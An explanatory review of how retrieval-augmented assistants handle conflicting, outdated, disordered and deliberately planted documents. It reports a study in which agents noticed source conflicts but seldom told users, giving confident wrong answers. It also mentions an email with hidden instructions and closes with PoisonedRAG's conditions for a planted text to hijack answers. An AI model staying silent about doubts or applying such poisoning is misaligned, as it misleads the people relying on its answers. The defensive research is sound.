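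The steering direction makes a model favour either the document or its memory, but it isn't designed to tell true documents from false ones. Pushing Llama towards the document raised its score on one retrieval benchmark from 62% to 82%, but that benchmark supplies deliberately false evidence and rewards the model for using it. Steering also lowered accuracy on questions that the models had answered perfectly, with no conflicting document present. A push towards memory cut accuracy to between 80.8% and 98.0%, depending on the data set, and a push towards documents cut it to between 85.5% and 91.7%.

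Lou and colleagues caution that other parts of the model may also contribute to the choice. Their method needs access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial models do not have.

### Document order

When documents disagree, their position can matter as well as their content. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, tested seven models on 5,781 sets of conflicting documents. On sets with a single correct answer, the best score was 68.0% when the documents carried different dates, 61.5% when one of them contained misinformation, and 44.3% when the conflict came from a faulty step of reasoning.

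Other sets required a balanced summary. For these, the researchers estimated each document's contribution by removing every combination of documents and measuring how much less probable the summary became. In Llama 3.1 8B's summaries of documents about different things with the same name, the first document accounted for 69.0% of the total, compared with about a third if the documents, about three per set, had contributed equally. The first document had the largest share in all seven models. Shuffling the documents did not help, because the model then relied most on whichever document was now first.

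A model's internal activations can reflect a conflict between documents even when the model scores poorly. In Llama, a simple classifier that read these activations could separate conflicting sets of documents from consistent ones quite well for most kinds of conflict. The researchers then shifted the activations towards the average of those each document produced on its own. This raised Llama's accuracy on dated documents from 19.5% to 38.7%, which is still low.

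Many systems place documents in the order the retriever ranked them. The forged notice ranked first in the meal-allowance example, so in such a system it would also be in the position that most influences the answer.

### Whether agents report a conflict

An agent that finds a conflict can, for example, search again or tell the user that the sources disagree. Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, recorded complete runs of five agents to see how often this happens. In some tasks, the researchers supplied contradictory passages. In others, the model started with a confident wrong belief and had to do many searches, which could turn up evidence against it. GPT-5 judged whether the agent recognised the conflict while working and whether its final answer expressed any doubt.

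Some agents were good at recognising conflicts but rarely reported them to the user. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Sonnet 4.6, scored 90% on a set of difficult web searches, on a measure that penalises both missed conflicts and false alarms. On another set of research questions, GPT-5 expressed doubt in only 1.6% of its wrong final answers, and Claude Code in 13.9%. Agents that ended with a wrong answer had frequently come across the right one early, most often in the first tenth of their steps. Across agents and data sets, higher accuracy was associated with fewer expressions of doubt in wrong answers.

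Sun and colleagues suggest that training and benchmarks may encourage agents to guess rather than admit uncertainty, since a guess is sometimes right and an admission of uncertainty scores nothing. They added a short passage to the agents' instructions, asking them to consider other readings of the evidence and to name unresolved conflicts. On the research questions, the rate at which agents admitted uncertainty rose to about 61% for both GPT-5 and Claude Code. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 30.1% to 23.2%.

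For an employee asking about her allowance, that might be a good trade-off. If the model says it found three different amounts, she can check with the finance department, but if it confidently answers $110, she may spend that much on a meal. Each model ran in only one agent program, so the experiment does not show whether the model or the software around it causes the silence. The judgements are also somewhat uncertain. Human annotators agreed with one another on whether the model had recognised a conflict in 76% of the steps they checked, and on whether it had expressed doubt in 85% of the final answers.

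### Why "trust documents less" is no remedy

Models often follow false documents, and *ClashEval* tested a way to make them more sceptical of all documents. Wu, Wu and Zou compared the model's confidence in its answers with and without the document, adjusted the two scales to make them comparable, and kept the more confident answer. For GPT-4o, errors from following a wrong document fell from 30.4% to 10.7% of all cases, while errors from ignoring a right one rose from 2.1% to 8.5%. (These figures are half the size of the earlier ones because they count both kinds of conflict together, with equal weight.) Accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%.

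That improvement depends on how often the test used wrong documents. The correction removed 19.7 points of one error and added 6.4 of the other. If the document is at fault in a share s of conflicts, the correction reduces the total only when

s > 6.4 / (19.7 + 6.4) ≈ 25%

For Llama 3, the same calculation gives about 52%. In a well-kept collection, the document will usually be right when it conflicts with what the model already knows, so the correction would do more harm than good.

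Documents are also most useful where a model's own knowledge is weakest. GPT-4o answered 8.8% of *ClashEval*'s news questions correctly alone and 97.1% with the right article. In experiments by Augenstein's group, reported in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025), documents changed models' answers more easily for facts that never change than for facts that change regularly. Models were therefore least likely to revise the answers most likely to be out of date, and making them more sceptical of documents in general would worsen this. The group also compared a wide range of techniques for managing conflicts between documents and models' own knowledge, and none was clearly best. These conflicts were rarer in text that systems had actually retrieved than in artificial tests, which is another reason to be careful with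 a remedy that affects every document.

In *RAGStress*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.7% with clean articles and stayed close to its unaided score with false ones, which shows that a model can accept good documents and still resist many bad ones. But it could already answer most of those exam questions without the articles. It can't do that for a question about a company's meal allowance. If the documents disagree about the allowance, lowering the model's trust in all of them by the same amount gives it no reason to choose $75 over $60 or $110. It would need information about which policy is in force and who wrote the notice.

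## Outdated documents

The 2023 travel policy would pass any check for forgery. The finance department wrote it, its date is accurate, and its figures were once correct. It is wrong now only because the company introduced another policy in September 2026, and nobody noted that on the old one.

The date of writing is therefore a poor guide to when a document applies. A rule applies from when it takes effect until something replaces it, and few policies include an end date, because nobody knows it when they are written. The right document is the one that applied at the time the question is about. Suppose the company pays the rate in force on the day of travel, and the employee claims in October for a trip she made in August 2026. The right answer is then $60, the rate in the older policy.

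RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported that outdated information was among the most common faults in 3,000 answers that AI assistants gave to news questions. Three assistants named Francis as pope after Leo XIV had succeeded him. Either an outdated page or the model's own training could have caused that mistake.

### How often a stale document overturns a right answer

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) isolated the effect of the document. They collected 317 questions whose official answer had changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. In 2024, for example, the US Supreme Court ended a forty-year-old doctrine under which courts deferred to federal agencies. Every outdated answer was once official, unlike the errors in *RAGStress*, which a language model invented.

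Their *poisoning rate* covers only questions that a model answers correctly without any document:

P = (right alone, but not right with the stale document) / (right alone)

This is the same quantity as *ClashEval*'s context bias, with a stale document as the wrong one.

Each outdated document was a single line giving a year and a recommendation. With no instruction about how to use it, that line turned 30% of Llama 3.1 8B's correct medical answers, and 37% of Qwen2.5 7B's, into wrong ones. When the prompt told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. The samples were small (53 and 51 questions), but the instruction made 19 more answers wrong in each model and corrected none. Labelling the outdated line "most current", without the instruction, raised Qwen's rate to 61% and barely affected Llama's.

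The same instruction helps when the document is current. In that case, six open models corrected 97–100% of the medical answers they had got wrong on their own, and kept all their correct answers. A developer who removes the instruction because outdated documents cause harm may also lose some of these corrections.

The next table gives the poisoning rates for all four subjects, with the instruction to follow the document.

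| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

Larger models were not consistently safer. GPT-5.5, which is much newer than these four, answered 92–100% of the questions correctly without documents, depending on the subject. One outdated document still overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. The effect was smaller in law (12 of 46), software (2 of 18) and platform policy (2 of 15), although the last two samples are too small to give a reliable rate. Full documents might produce different rates, because a one-line summary contains few signs that it is unreliable.

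The poisoning rate leaves out questions on which a model's own knowledge is out of date. When a retrieved document matches that outdated knowledge, there is no conflict between the two to reveal the error. All twelve models in the main comparison did worse on recent medical changes than on ones settled years before their training. GPT-4o, for instance, scored 76% on recent changes and 100% on settled ones.

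### Changing only the date

Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether models take account of when they are answering. They used 50 changes for which official sources show when the old guidance stopped applying. The document, question and answer options stayed the same, and only the stated date of the question changed. One date fell while the old guidance was valid and the other after it had lapsed. The *applicability gap* is the difference in how often the model gave the old answer:

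G = share of old answers while valid − share of old answers after lapsing

A model that switches answers every time scores 1, and one that ignores the date scores 0. In two other versions of the test, the prompt also stated when the guidance stopped applying.

| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a small table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
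| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The likely reason is that the document's date comes before both question dates, so the dates-only prompt doesn't include the date the guidance lapsed. The model has to remember the change and connect it with the document. When the prompt includes that date, the model only has to compare two dates, which the large models did almost perfectly.

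Measurements inside the two large models fit this explanation. On up to 20 questions per model, the researchers swapped the activations at the question date between the "valid" and "lapsed" prompts. This shifted the preference between the two answers by 23.1 logits in Qwen and 7.8 in Llama (a logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token). Swapping the activations at the document's date shifted the preference by at most 0.04 logits. The components that carried the effect also contributed to ordinary date comparisons and to checking a number against a threshold.

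Asking a model to judge whether a document is out of date worked badly, at least with small models. Llama 3.1 8B labelled all 87 stale medical recommendations as superseded, but it gave the same label to 39 of the 87 current ones. Qwen2.5 7B labelled most of the stale ones "uncertain". When a separate prompt told Llama to follow the document, it still failed on 35 of 53 questions, although it had labelled all those documents as superseded.

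### Outdated pages in search results

These experiments put the outdated document straight into the prompt. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, measured how often a search would return an outdated document. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from 2024, extracted facts that had changed, and built a search engine that searched both old and new versions of the articles.

With ordinary keyword search, an outdated document appeared in the top five results for 88% of questions, and a current one for 87%. Lowering each document's score as it aged reduced the figure for outdated documents to 50%, but also reduced the figure for current ones to 70%. Two embedding models and a reranker did no better at separating old from new, and those that were better at finding current passages also returned more outdated ones.

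The team then measured how one outdated passage affected the answers. Each prompt contained a current passage, two irrelevant ones, today's date, the date of every passage and an instruction to prefer the most recent information. Adding one outdated passage lowered the share of correct answers by 12 points for Llama 3.1 70B, 21 for Llama 3.1 8B and 23 for Qwen2.5 7B. The share of wrong answers rose by 10 to 16 points. Adding another irrelevant passage instead usually lowered the share of correct answers by about a point or less.

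Sorting the passages by date was not a general solution, because the better order depended on the model. With only the current and the outdated passage in the prompt, Llama 70B got 90% right when the newer passage came first and 75% when the older one came first. Qwen 7B did better with the older passage first, getting 70% right versus 42%.

*HoH* may overstate the retrieval problem for the web, because its outdated documents are earlier versions of the current articles and nearly identical to them. Its setup closely resembles a company folder with two editions of a travel policy. The models it tested are from 2024, so outdated documents may affect the answers of today's models less.

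### Ranking newer documents higher

The simplest remedy adds recency to the retrieval score. The reranker that Ahmed and colleagues tested combines three numbers for each document:

score = (similarity + recency) / 2 + notice / 10

Similarity is the cosine similarity to the question. Recency is the document's year, scaled from 0 for the oldest in the index to 1 for the newest. Notice is 1 if the text contains explicit wording about one rule superseding another, and 0 otherwise. With correct dates, this scoring lowered poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points for Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o in law and medicine, but between 53% and 61% of answers were still poisoned. The scaling may be partly responsible, because in an index that spans thirty years, two editions three years apart differ by only 0.05 in the final score.

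A half-life avoids that problem but needs a suitable setting. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* uses

score = α × cos(q, d) + (1 − α) × 0.5^(age / h)

where h is the time in which the recency part halves. Its defaults, chosen for security logs, are α = 0.7 and h = 14 days. On descriptions of software vulnerabilities, the newest relevant item never reached the top ten by similarity alone, and did so for 60% of queries with a recency term. On a large set of login records the method succeeded every time with a tuned weight and never with the default one.

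The meal-allowance example shows why the setting matters. The similarities below are those used earlier, and the ages are invented.

| Document | Age | Similarity | Score, h = 14 days | Score, h = 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged notice ($110) | 1 month | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| 2023 policy ($60) | 3 years | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Current policy ($75) | 3 months | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| Email with hidden instructions | Today | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

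With a 14-day half-life, both policies count as old, so the 2023 edition keeps its small lead and the current policy misses the top three. With a one-year half-life, the current policy makes the top three and the 2023 edition drops out.

No single half-life suits every kind of fact. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) gives the example of a patient's file in which a genetic test result stays true while the treatments change. Its method therefore gives each kind of fact its own half-life, which someone has to choose or learn.

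### Recording when a document applies and what replaced it

If the index stores a start and an end for each document, the system can exclude documents instead of merely lowering their scores. It uses document d for a question about date t only if

start(d) ≤ t < end(d)

This selects the 2023 policy for the August trip and the current policy for a trip in October. Filtering by the date a document was written can fail here. If finance published the new policy in July, a search limited to documents written by 20 August would include it, although it did not yet apply.

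The end date usually becomes known only when the replacement appears, so somebody has to add it to the old record then. A link from each version to the next has the same effect. *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) uses an index of this kind, which records each passage's document and version and puts the versions in order. A language model identifies which version a question concerns, and the search covers only that version.

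Language models using ordinary retrieval correctly answered 34–58% of 869 questions about software documentation, depending on the model. The version index raised this to 79–87%. In the one model tested with both, a plain filter on document and version labels did about as well as the full graph of links (85.5% and 86.1%), so a company might get much of the benefit from well-kept labels.

The graph helped more with questions about changes. There may be no document that states when the allowance rose to $75, because the old policy gives one figure and the new policy gives another. VersionRAG compares neighbouring versions in advance and stores each difference as a separate fact. With this addition, accuracy reached 84–94%. On 547 questions about amended UK laws, the full system scored 68–75%, compared with 21–26% for ordinary retrieval.

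Indexing used slightly fewer language-model tokens than the documents contain, while a general-purpose graph method used more than twenty times the documents' token count. The method needs a reliable version history. When the team removed about three quarters of the versions, the system identified the exact version of a change in 20% of cases instead of 82%, although it usually still found the right interval between the remaining versions. It also assumes that versions form a single line, but software often has several parallel lines.

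### Memory stores that retire old facts

An agent with a persistent memory gathers facts from many sources, often without version labels. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) describes a store that splits simple statements into a subject, a relation and a value, such as *meal allowance*, *daily amount* and *$60*. When a new statement has the same subject and relation but a different value, the store marks the old statement as retired and stops retrieving it.

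Embedding similarity could not distinguish contradictions from rewordings. In a test on 98 pairs of statements, contradictions averaged a similarity of 0.81 to the original, and rewordings averaged 0.80.

A small model answering questions about changed software facts gave the old value in 15–40% of cases with ordinary retrieval and in 0–3% with the memory store. Retrieval from the store took no longer. However, the store is Yadav's own product, and each of the four tests had only 20 to 30 templated examples. The step that splits statements into parts worked 97% of the time on the templates but only about 44% of the time on messier sentences.

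A follow-up, *When Old Facts Return* (Yadav, 2026), found a more basic weakness using 130 changes from real software fixes. The store at first answered 98.5% of the questions correctly. After the agent reread each old statement once, accuracy fell to 10.8%, because the store treated the old value as the latest one and restored it. A rule against restoring retired values brought accuracy back to 97.7%.

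That rule fails when a value changes back to an earlier one. Suppose the store receives $60, then $75, then $60 again. The agent may have reopened the 2023 policy, or the company may have cut the allowance back. The right answer is $75 in the first case and $60 in the second, but the sequence is the same, so no rule based only on the values and their order can be correct in both. The store needs a record of whether the latest statement reports a change.

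Stating each former value in the prompt alongside the current one also reduced the small model's accuracy, from 95.4% to 84.6%. The small models in the tests by Ahmed and colleagues also made limited use of stated end dates. For such models, leaving retired values out of the context is probably safer unless the question is about the past.

### When the newest document is the wrong one

Preferring recent pages fails most clearly on questions about the past. Stuhlmann and colleagues asked about a setting in version 2.0 of the software library PyTorch, but the setting was added only in a later version. Ordinary retrieval ranked the 2.0 page last of seven because the later pages all describe the setting, and favoring recent pages would not have helped. Version numbers are not always in date order either. For example, the documentation for Python 3.6.15 is newer than that for 3.8.10.

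One response is to classify the question first. In *Adaptive Temporal Retrieval for Time-Sensitive Question Answering*, Agarwal, Kumar and Kumar (2026) sort questions into current, historical and timeless, and for historical ones look for evidence near the date in question. On 500 questions about changing facts in Wikipedia, the selected text contained the answer in 29.6% of cases, compared with 27.0% for a fixed window of two years either side, a small gain that could be due to chance. Most of the system's overall improvement came from other parts, such as restricting the search to the right subject.

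Sorting by date alone can also exclude the relevant document. When a system in Yadav's follow-up put the newest statements first, the model attempted only 72 of the 130 questions, probably because recent statements about other subjects had displaced the ones it needed.

Wrong dates are worse than missing ones. When Ahmed and colleagues removed the dates, their reranker reduced poisoning by 4 points at best and increased it by 1 point at worst. When they supplied incorrect dates, it never selected the current document in any of the four subjects.

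A document's date can be wrong without any deceit, since copying or resaving an old policy can give it a new date. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, note that most updates to web pages are minor edits that still reset the displayed date. They put invented publication dates in front of passages and asked seven language models to rank the passages by relevance. The dates moved individual passages by up to 95 places out of 100, and every model favoured newer-looking passages. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the larger ones were less affected. Together with the date test by Ahmed and colleagues, this suggests that a model can treat a recent date as a sign of quality without checking whether the content still applies.

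A recent document can also be false. In the table of half-lives, the setting that moves the current policy up the ranking also puts the forged notice first and the hostile email second. An attacker can also claim that the right answer is outdated, which exploits the preference for recent documents that protects against stale ones.

Supersession records have the same weakness if the system reads them from the documents' own text, because the forged notice could state that it replaces the September policy. Yadav therefore argues that evidence of a change must come from a source whose origin and authority the system has established. In the example, that source could be a policy register that only the finance department can edit.

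## Disordered private document collections

A policy register covers only the documents that somebody enters in it. Drafts, chat messages and slides rarely get that treatment, and they can mislead an assistant even if everyone who wrote them was honest. Suppose the rise from $60 to $75 also left these traces in the company's files:

- an August draft of the new policy, in the same folder as the final version, which proposes $70;
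- a copy of the 2023 policy that the sales team saved and has since edited for its own trips;
- a chat message in which a manager allows her team $90 a day in expensive cities;
- a scanned table of rates for each city.

The draft never took effect, and the sales team's copy no longer matches the original. The manager may not have had the authority to make an exception. Text-recognition software could read every digit in the scanned table correctly but misread the columns and attach a rate to the wrong city. *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (2026), a test on 11 kinds of difficult industrial documents, found that errors of structure and meaning can cause substantial retrieval failures even when few characters are wrong.

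Sometimes the answer to a question is spread across several sources. A policy document might give the amount an employee can claim, a chat message might add an exception, and the expense system might give the deadline. An assistant that finds only the policy will leave out the exception and the deadline, but its answer will still look complete.

Staff who search by hand can judge a file by more than its text. They can see that a folder is named "Old drafts", or that the author left the company years ago. They know that travel rules come from finance, so they look there first, and a colleague may tell them to ignore the sales team's copy. An assistant connected to every system searches all of them at once and receives passages cut from the middle of documents. The model receives the folder name and author only if the developer attaches them to each passage, and the colleague's advice may not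 exist in writing.

### A simulated company

Companies can't publish their internal files without breaching confidentiality, so researchers have to build imitations. In *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026) generated about 512,000 documents for a fictional technology company. Several of the researchers work for Onyx, an AI software company.

The corpus starts from a description of the company, its main initiatives, a staff directory, a folder structure and formatting rules for each kind of file, all written with a language model's help. A model then wrote the documents for each project. It had a list of the project's other documents and could open those already written, so the files refer to the same meetings and decisions. A cheaper process wrote most of the corpus, one narrow topic at a time to keep the model from repeating itself. In a trial with only the company description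 as a guide, more than 40 of 100 documents had a near-duplicate.

Chat messages and emails make up about four-fifths of the corpus, and the company wiki about 1%. The team then added disorder by moving some documents to random folders and others to plausible but wrong ones, writing near-copies with specific facts changed, and scattering informal files in odd places.

The collection resembles real company data on one measure. The average similarity between a document and its ten nearest neighbours was 0.83, the same as in a sample of Onyx's own files, while in a set of web pages it was 0.69. Company documents tend to cover the same few subjects, which makes the right one harder to pick out.

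The team wrote 500 questions and used them to compare keyword search, embedding search and an agent that explored the folders with command-line tools. GPT-5.4 wrote and graded all the answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| What the question needs | Questions | Keywords | Embeddings | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One document, similar wording | 175 | 79.4 | 50.3 | 65.7 |
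| One document, different wording | 125 | 44.8 | 32.8 | 42.4 |
| Distant parts of one long document | 40 | 85.0 | 57.5 | 75.0 |
| Several documents from one project | 40 | 60.0 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| The one document that meets stated conditions | 30 | 76.7 | 76.7 | 76.7 |
| A choice between conflicting documents | 20 | 90.0 | 60.0 | 80.0 |
| Every relevant document | 20 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 35.0 |
| An informal or off-topic file | 20 | 85.0 | 75.0 | 90.0 |
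| A broad view of the corpus | 10 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Recognition that the files hold no answer | 20 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| All questions | 500 | 68.8 | 51.4 | 60.6 |

Scattered information caused more problems than contradictory information. The team had spread the facts for some questions over groups of 4 to 10 files, and answering them required every relevant file. Keyword search found 46.5% of the necessary files. The agent found 59.0%, but it could take up to ten minutes per question. Embedding search did worst overall, possibly because embedding models are trained on public text, which contains few internal codenames and acronyms. Both keyword and embedding search found a smaller share of the right files as the corpus grew from 5,000 documents to its full size.

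The 90% score on conflicting documents is weak evidence that the problem is minor, because it means 18 correct answers out of only 20 questions. The team built those questions from the near-copies.

In *MMEnterprise-Bench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested conflicts on a larger scale. They simulated 30 projects in which staff share results, notice errors and correct them, and kept all the earlier records. A corrected figure might appear in a chat message, an email and a revised data sheet while a notes page still gives the old one. The corpus has 7,140 records, including slides and charts.

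GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model overall, correctly answered 36.3% of the 212 questions about conflicting sources when given 10 retrieved records and 55.2% when given 50, so part of the difficulty with 10 records was that retrieval had missed the correction. Some models did worse on other questions when given more records. Gemini 3.8 Flash recognised 87.4% of unanswerable questions with 10 records and 74.7% with 50. These figures are not directly comparable with the 90%, because the models, records and questions all differ, but the simulation probably better reflects how a correction spreads through a real company.

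### Auditing a corpus for contradictions

A company can also look for contradictions before anyone asks a question. González and Díaz (2026), in *A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Auditing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, describe a method with four steps:

1. A language model reads each document and extracts facts as an entity, an attribute and a value, along with the document's name. The current policy yields *meal allowance, daily amount, $75*.
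2. The software groups facts that share an entity and an attribute, ignoring capital letters and accents.
3. It flags an entity–attribute pair as conflicting if at least two documents give different values, and lists those documents.
4. It computes a score for the corpus:

consistency = 1 − (conflicting pairs / tracked pairs)

Every pair the model extracts counts as tracked, even if it appears in only one document. If the audit tracks 40 pairs in the company's travel files and flags 6, the score is 1 − 6/40 = 0.85. Adding documents with 60 uncontested pairs would raise it to 0.94 without resolving any of the six conflicts. The list of conflicting documents is more useful than the score because somebody can act on it.

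The comparison in step 3 is crude. It treats "$75" and "75 dollars" as a conflict, and it misses a real conflict if the old policy uses the term "per diem" and the new one uses "meal allowance". It would also flag the 2023 and 2026 policies as conflicting unless the extracted facts include the dates.

González and Díaz tested the method on four small collections of reference articles, using the same 25 questions for each. They measured *retrieval similarity*, the average similarity between a question and the passages retrieved for it. They also had a language model rate *answer consistency* from 0 to 1, based on whether the answer fitted the question and the retrieved passages supported it without contradiction.

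| Collection | Documents | Corpus consistency | Retrieval similarity | Answer consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5 | 1.00 | 0.871 | 0.984 |
| Clean plus contradictory copies | 10 | 0.93 | 0.884 | 0.878 |
| Badly structured | 5 | 1.00 | 0.846 | 0.932 |
| All kinds together | 20 | 0.89 | 0.865 | 0.924 |

The collection with contradictory copies had the highest retrieval similarity and the lowest answer consistency. The low consistency is unsurprising, since the researchers had planted the contradictions, but the similarity scores did not reflect them.

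Some correct answers were also based on conflicting evidence. When asked when Louis XVI was executed, the system correctly answered 21 January 1793, but it had also retrieved a passage that gave 28 January. The rating for that answer was only 0.41. A company that checks only whether answers are right would miss the conflict, and a differently worded question might lead the system to give the other date.

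This was a small study, with 20 distinct documents, one run per question and one person checking the answers. The same model, Mistral Small 4, extracted the facts, wrote the answers and rated them, and nobody independently validated its ratings. In a check, the extraction missed six of 40 known facts. Both researchers work for Mentomy AI and ran the tests on its platform, Mentomy. Their results illustrate the method but do not show how well it would work on a real company's files.

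### Permissions

Copilot uses only files that the user has permission to open, but many employees have access to far more than anyone intended. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, lists the usual reasons: sites shared with the whole company, public links, and group access that nobody has reviewed in years. Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity sells monitoring for AI agents, told John that such permission systems relied on the effort of searching to deter curious staff. An agent can do that searching for them. Palmer (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns*, reports on a survey of security leaders by the vendor CoreView, which found that two-thirds of the organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot over fears that it could expose confidential data.

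Permissions also affect whether an answer is right. If only the finance department can open the current travel policy but everyone can open the sales team's outdated copy, an assistant that obeys the permissions will answer employees outside finance from the outdated copy.

Besides relying on access permissions, companies can label files as confidential and forbid the assistant to process them. In early 2026, Copilot Chat drew on labelled emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders despite this rule. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) dates the first customer reports to 21 January and Microsoft's advisory, which attributed the problem to a code error, to 3 February. CPO Magazine reported Microsoft's reply that nobody had seen a message they could not already open, and John adds that the company has since addressed the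 fault. By Microsoft's account, then, the error affected only the rule on labelled files, and the permission checks still worked.

A developer also has to decide when the software checks permissions. It can search all the documents and then filter out forbidden passages, or it can search only permitted documents. Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, compared the two designs on 50,000 documents. In 1,000 queries that simulated faults in the filter, filtering after the search exposed another group's documents in 0.2% of cases, while searching only permitted documents exposed none. The 0.2% depends on the faults they chose to simulate, so it is not an estimate of how often real systems leak.

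Restricting the search to documents the user may open also protects the quality of the answer. If the system instead retrieves the top three passages (k = 3) and then removes two that the user may not open, the model receives only one passage, even if a permitted one ranked fourth. Neither design protects documents whose permissions are too broad.

### Deleted documents

*ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) found that Microsoft 365 Copilot could answer from a confidential document after its owner had deleted it. Copilot searched an index that it refreshed at intervals, so deleted text remained available until the next refresh.

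The researchers repeated the same question until the answer changed. Text from a genuine document stayed in the answers for about 164 seconds after they deleted the file, and for about 183 seconds when they removed the text but kept the file. A planted false report disappeared after about 42 seconds, but until then Copilot cited it with a dead link, so the reader could not check who had written it.

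Even a few minutes' delay can undo a quick correction. Someone who shares a confidential file by mistake and withdraws it a moment later may assume that nobody opened it, while the index has already copied the text. Mandy (2024) notes in *ConfusedPilot* that the supervising researcher, Mohit Tiwari, is also chief executive of Symmetry Systems, a data security company. The timings date from 2024 and depend on how often the service refreshes its index, so they may not apply to Copilot today. Budigi and Sirigiri's alternative removes the delay by storing documents, embeddings and permissions in one database and updating them together.

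Updating or deleting a document doesn't change copies of its content elsewhere. RoyChowdhury and colleagues describe how a user can save Copilot's answer in a new document, which Copilot may later retrieve as a source. If the employee pastes "the allowance is $60" into her team's travel guide, deleting the 2023 policy won't remove that sentence from the guide.

### Owners, duplicates and citations

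Software can find two documents that disagree, but often only a person with authority over the subject can decide which is right. Naming an owner gives the company somebody to ask. Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, calls the lack of guardrails at Copilot's launch "staggering". In November 2026 Microsoft announced the general release of administration tools that list sites (shared collections of files) that are overshared, inactive, outdated or ownerless. An active site with a named owner can still hold a stray draft, so someone has to sort the individual files.

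Removing duplicates is safe when the copies are identical. Near-copies are riskier to remove, because embeddings cannot reliably separate a rewording from a contradiction, as Yadav's test of paired statements showed. A tool that merged similar files automatically could keep the 2023 policy and delete the current one. An audit that lists the differing values lets the owner choose the current version. The owner should archive old editions with their dates instead of deleting them, since claims for earlier trips may depend on them.

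Citations let the user check an answer, provided they are accurate. Kabra, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenT*, ran an ordinary RAG assistant at Bloomberg for a month, with 55 users and about 4,000 questions. It sometimes invented links, and sometimes cited a real document that did not contain the text in question. Their remedy makes a model first copy passages word for word from the retrieved documents. Software then checks each passage against its cited source:

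overlap = (five-word sequences also in the source) / (five-word sequences in the passage)

The software keeps the whole passage if its overlap is above 0.7, and only the matching part if the overlap is lower but not zero. If the overlap is zero, the software looks for the passage in the other retrieved documents and either corrects the link or discards the passage. The model writes its answer from what remains.

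On about 500 questions from the pilot, the share of Llama 3.3 70B's answers that linked to a document the system had not retrieved fell from 18% to zero, and the share that cited at least one source chosen by experts rose from 73% to 93%. The check confirms that the quoted words appear in the document, so an exact quotation from the 2023 policy would pass.

### Showing the conflict to the user

An assistant that finds two amounts can show both. In an example from RoyChowdhury and colleagues, Copilot summarised two contradictory sales reports and linked to both. Many models do this only some of the time. *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) built a separate test from real questions in company logs. It included 309 cases with contradictory documents, and the 13 models tested recognised the conflict in between 18.5% (GPT-4.1) and 44.3% (DeepSeek R1) of them.

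All 13 models did better when the prompt included explicit rules for handling evidence, such as citing both sides of a disagreement. The cases with rules were different from those without, so some of the gain may come from the cases themselves. The rules helped much less when the documents lacked the answer. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, declined to answer in only 42.7% of those cases, while GPT-5.4 had a perfect score on 20 such questions in EnterpriseRAG-Bench. Differences in the models and the questions could both contribute to that gap.

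Because models overlook conflicts, *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds a separate detection step and leaves the decision to a person. But showing every disagreement would make the useful warnings easy to miss. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) argues that conflicts have different causes and need different handling. If the dates are reliable, an assistant can use them to choose between $60 and $75, and it can ignore the draft if the file is labeled as one. The manager's $90 is harder because it might be a valid exception. The assistant can show the employee both amounts with their sources and notify the policy's owner. The employee has no authority to settle the question, and until the owner does, the next person who asks will run into the same contradiction.

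## False documents planted in a collection

The forged notice that puts the meal allowance at $110 differs from an outdated policy or a stray draft because somebody wrote it to produce a particular wrong answer. Most research on corpus poisoning is about these targeted attacks. An attacker picks a question and a false answer, then adds documents to the corpus so that the system gives that answer to anyone who asks the question.

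### Two conditions for a planted document

Later work has mostly followed *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) in how it defines the problem. The attacker can add a few texts to the corpus but cannot read it or query the language model. Anyone who can edit a public web page or save a file in a shared folder can add such texts. *PoisonedRAG* cites a conservative estimate that malicious edits could get into 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

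To make the model F give the false answer a to question q, a planted text p has to meet two conditions:

retrieval condition: p ∈ R(q, D ∪ {p})

generation condition: F(q, {p}) = a

Under the retrieval condition, the retriever must rank the planted text among its top k results when it searches the collection that contains it. Under the generation condition, the model must give the false answer when the planted text is the only document in its context. Zou and colleagues reason that a text that works alone is also more likely to work alongside others.

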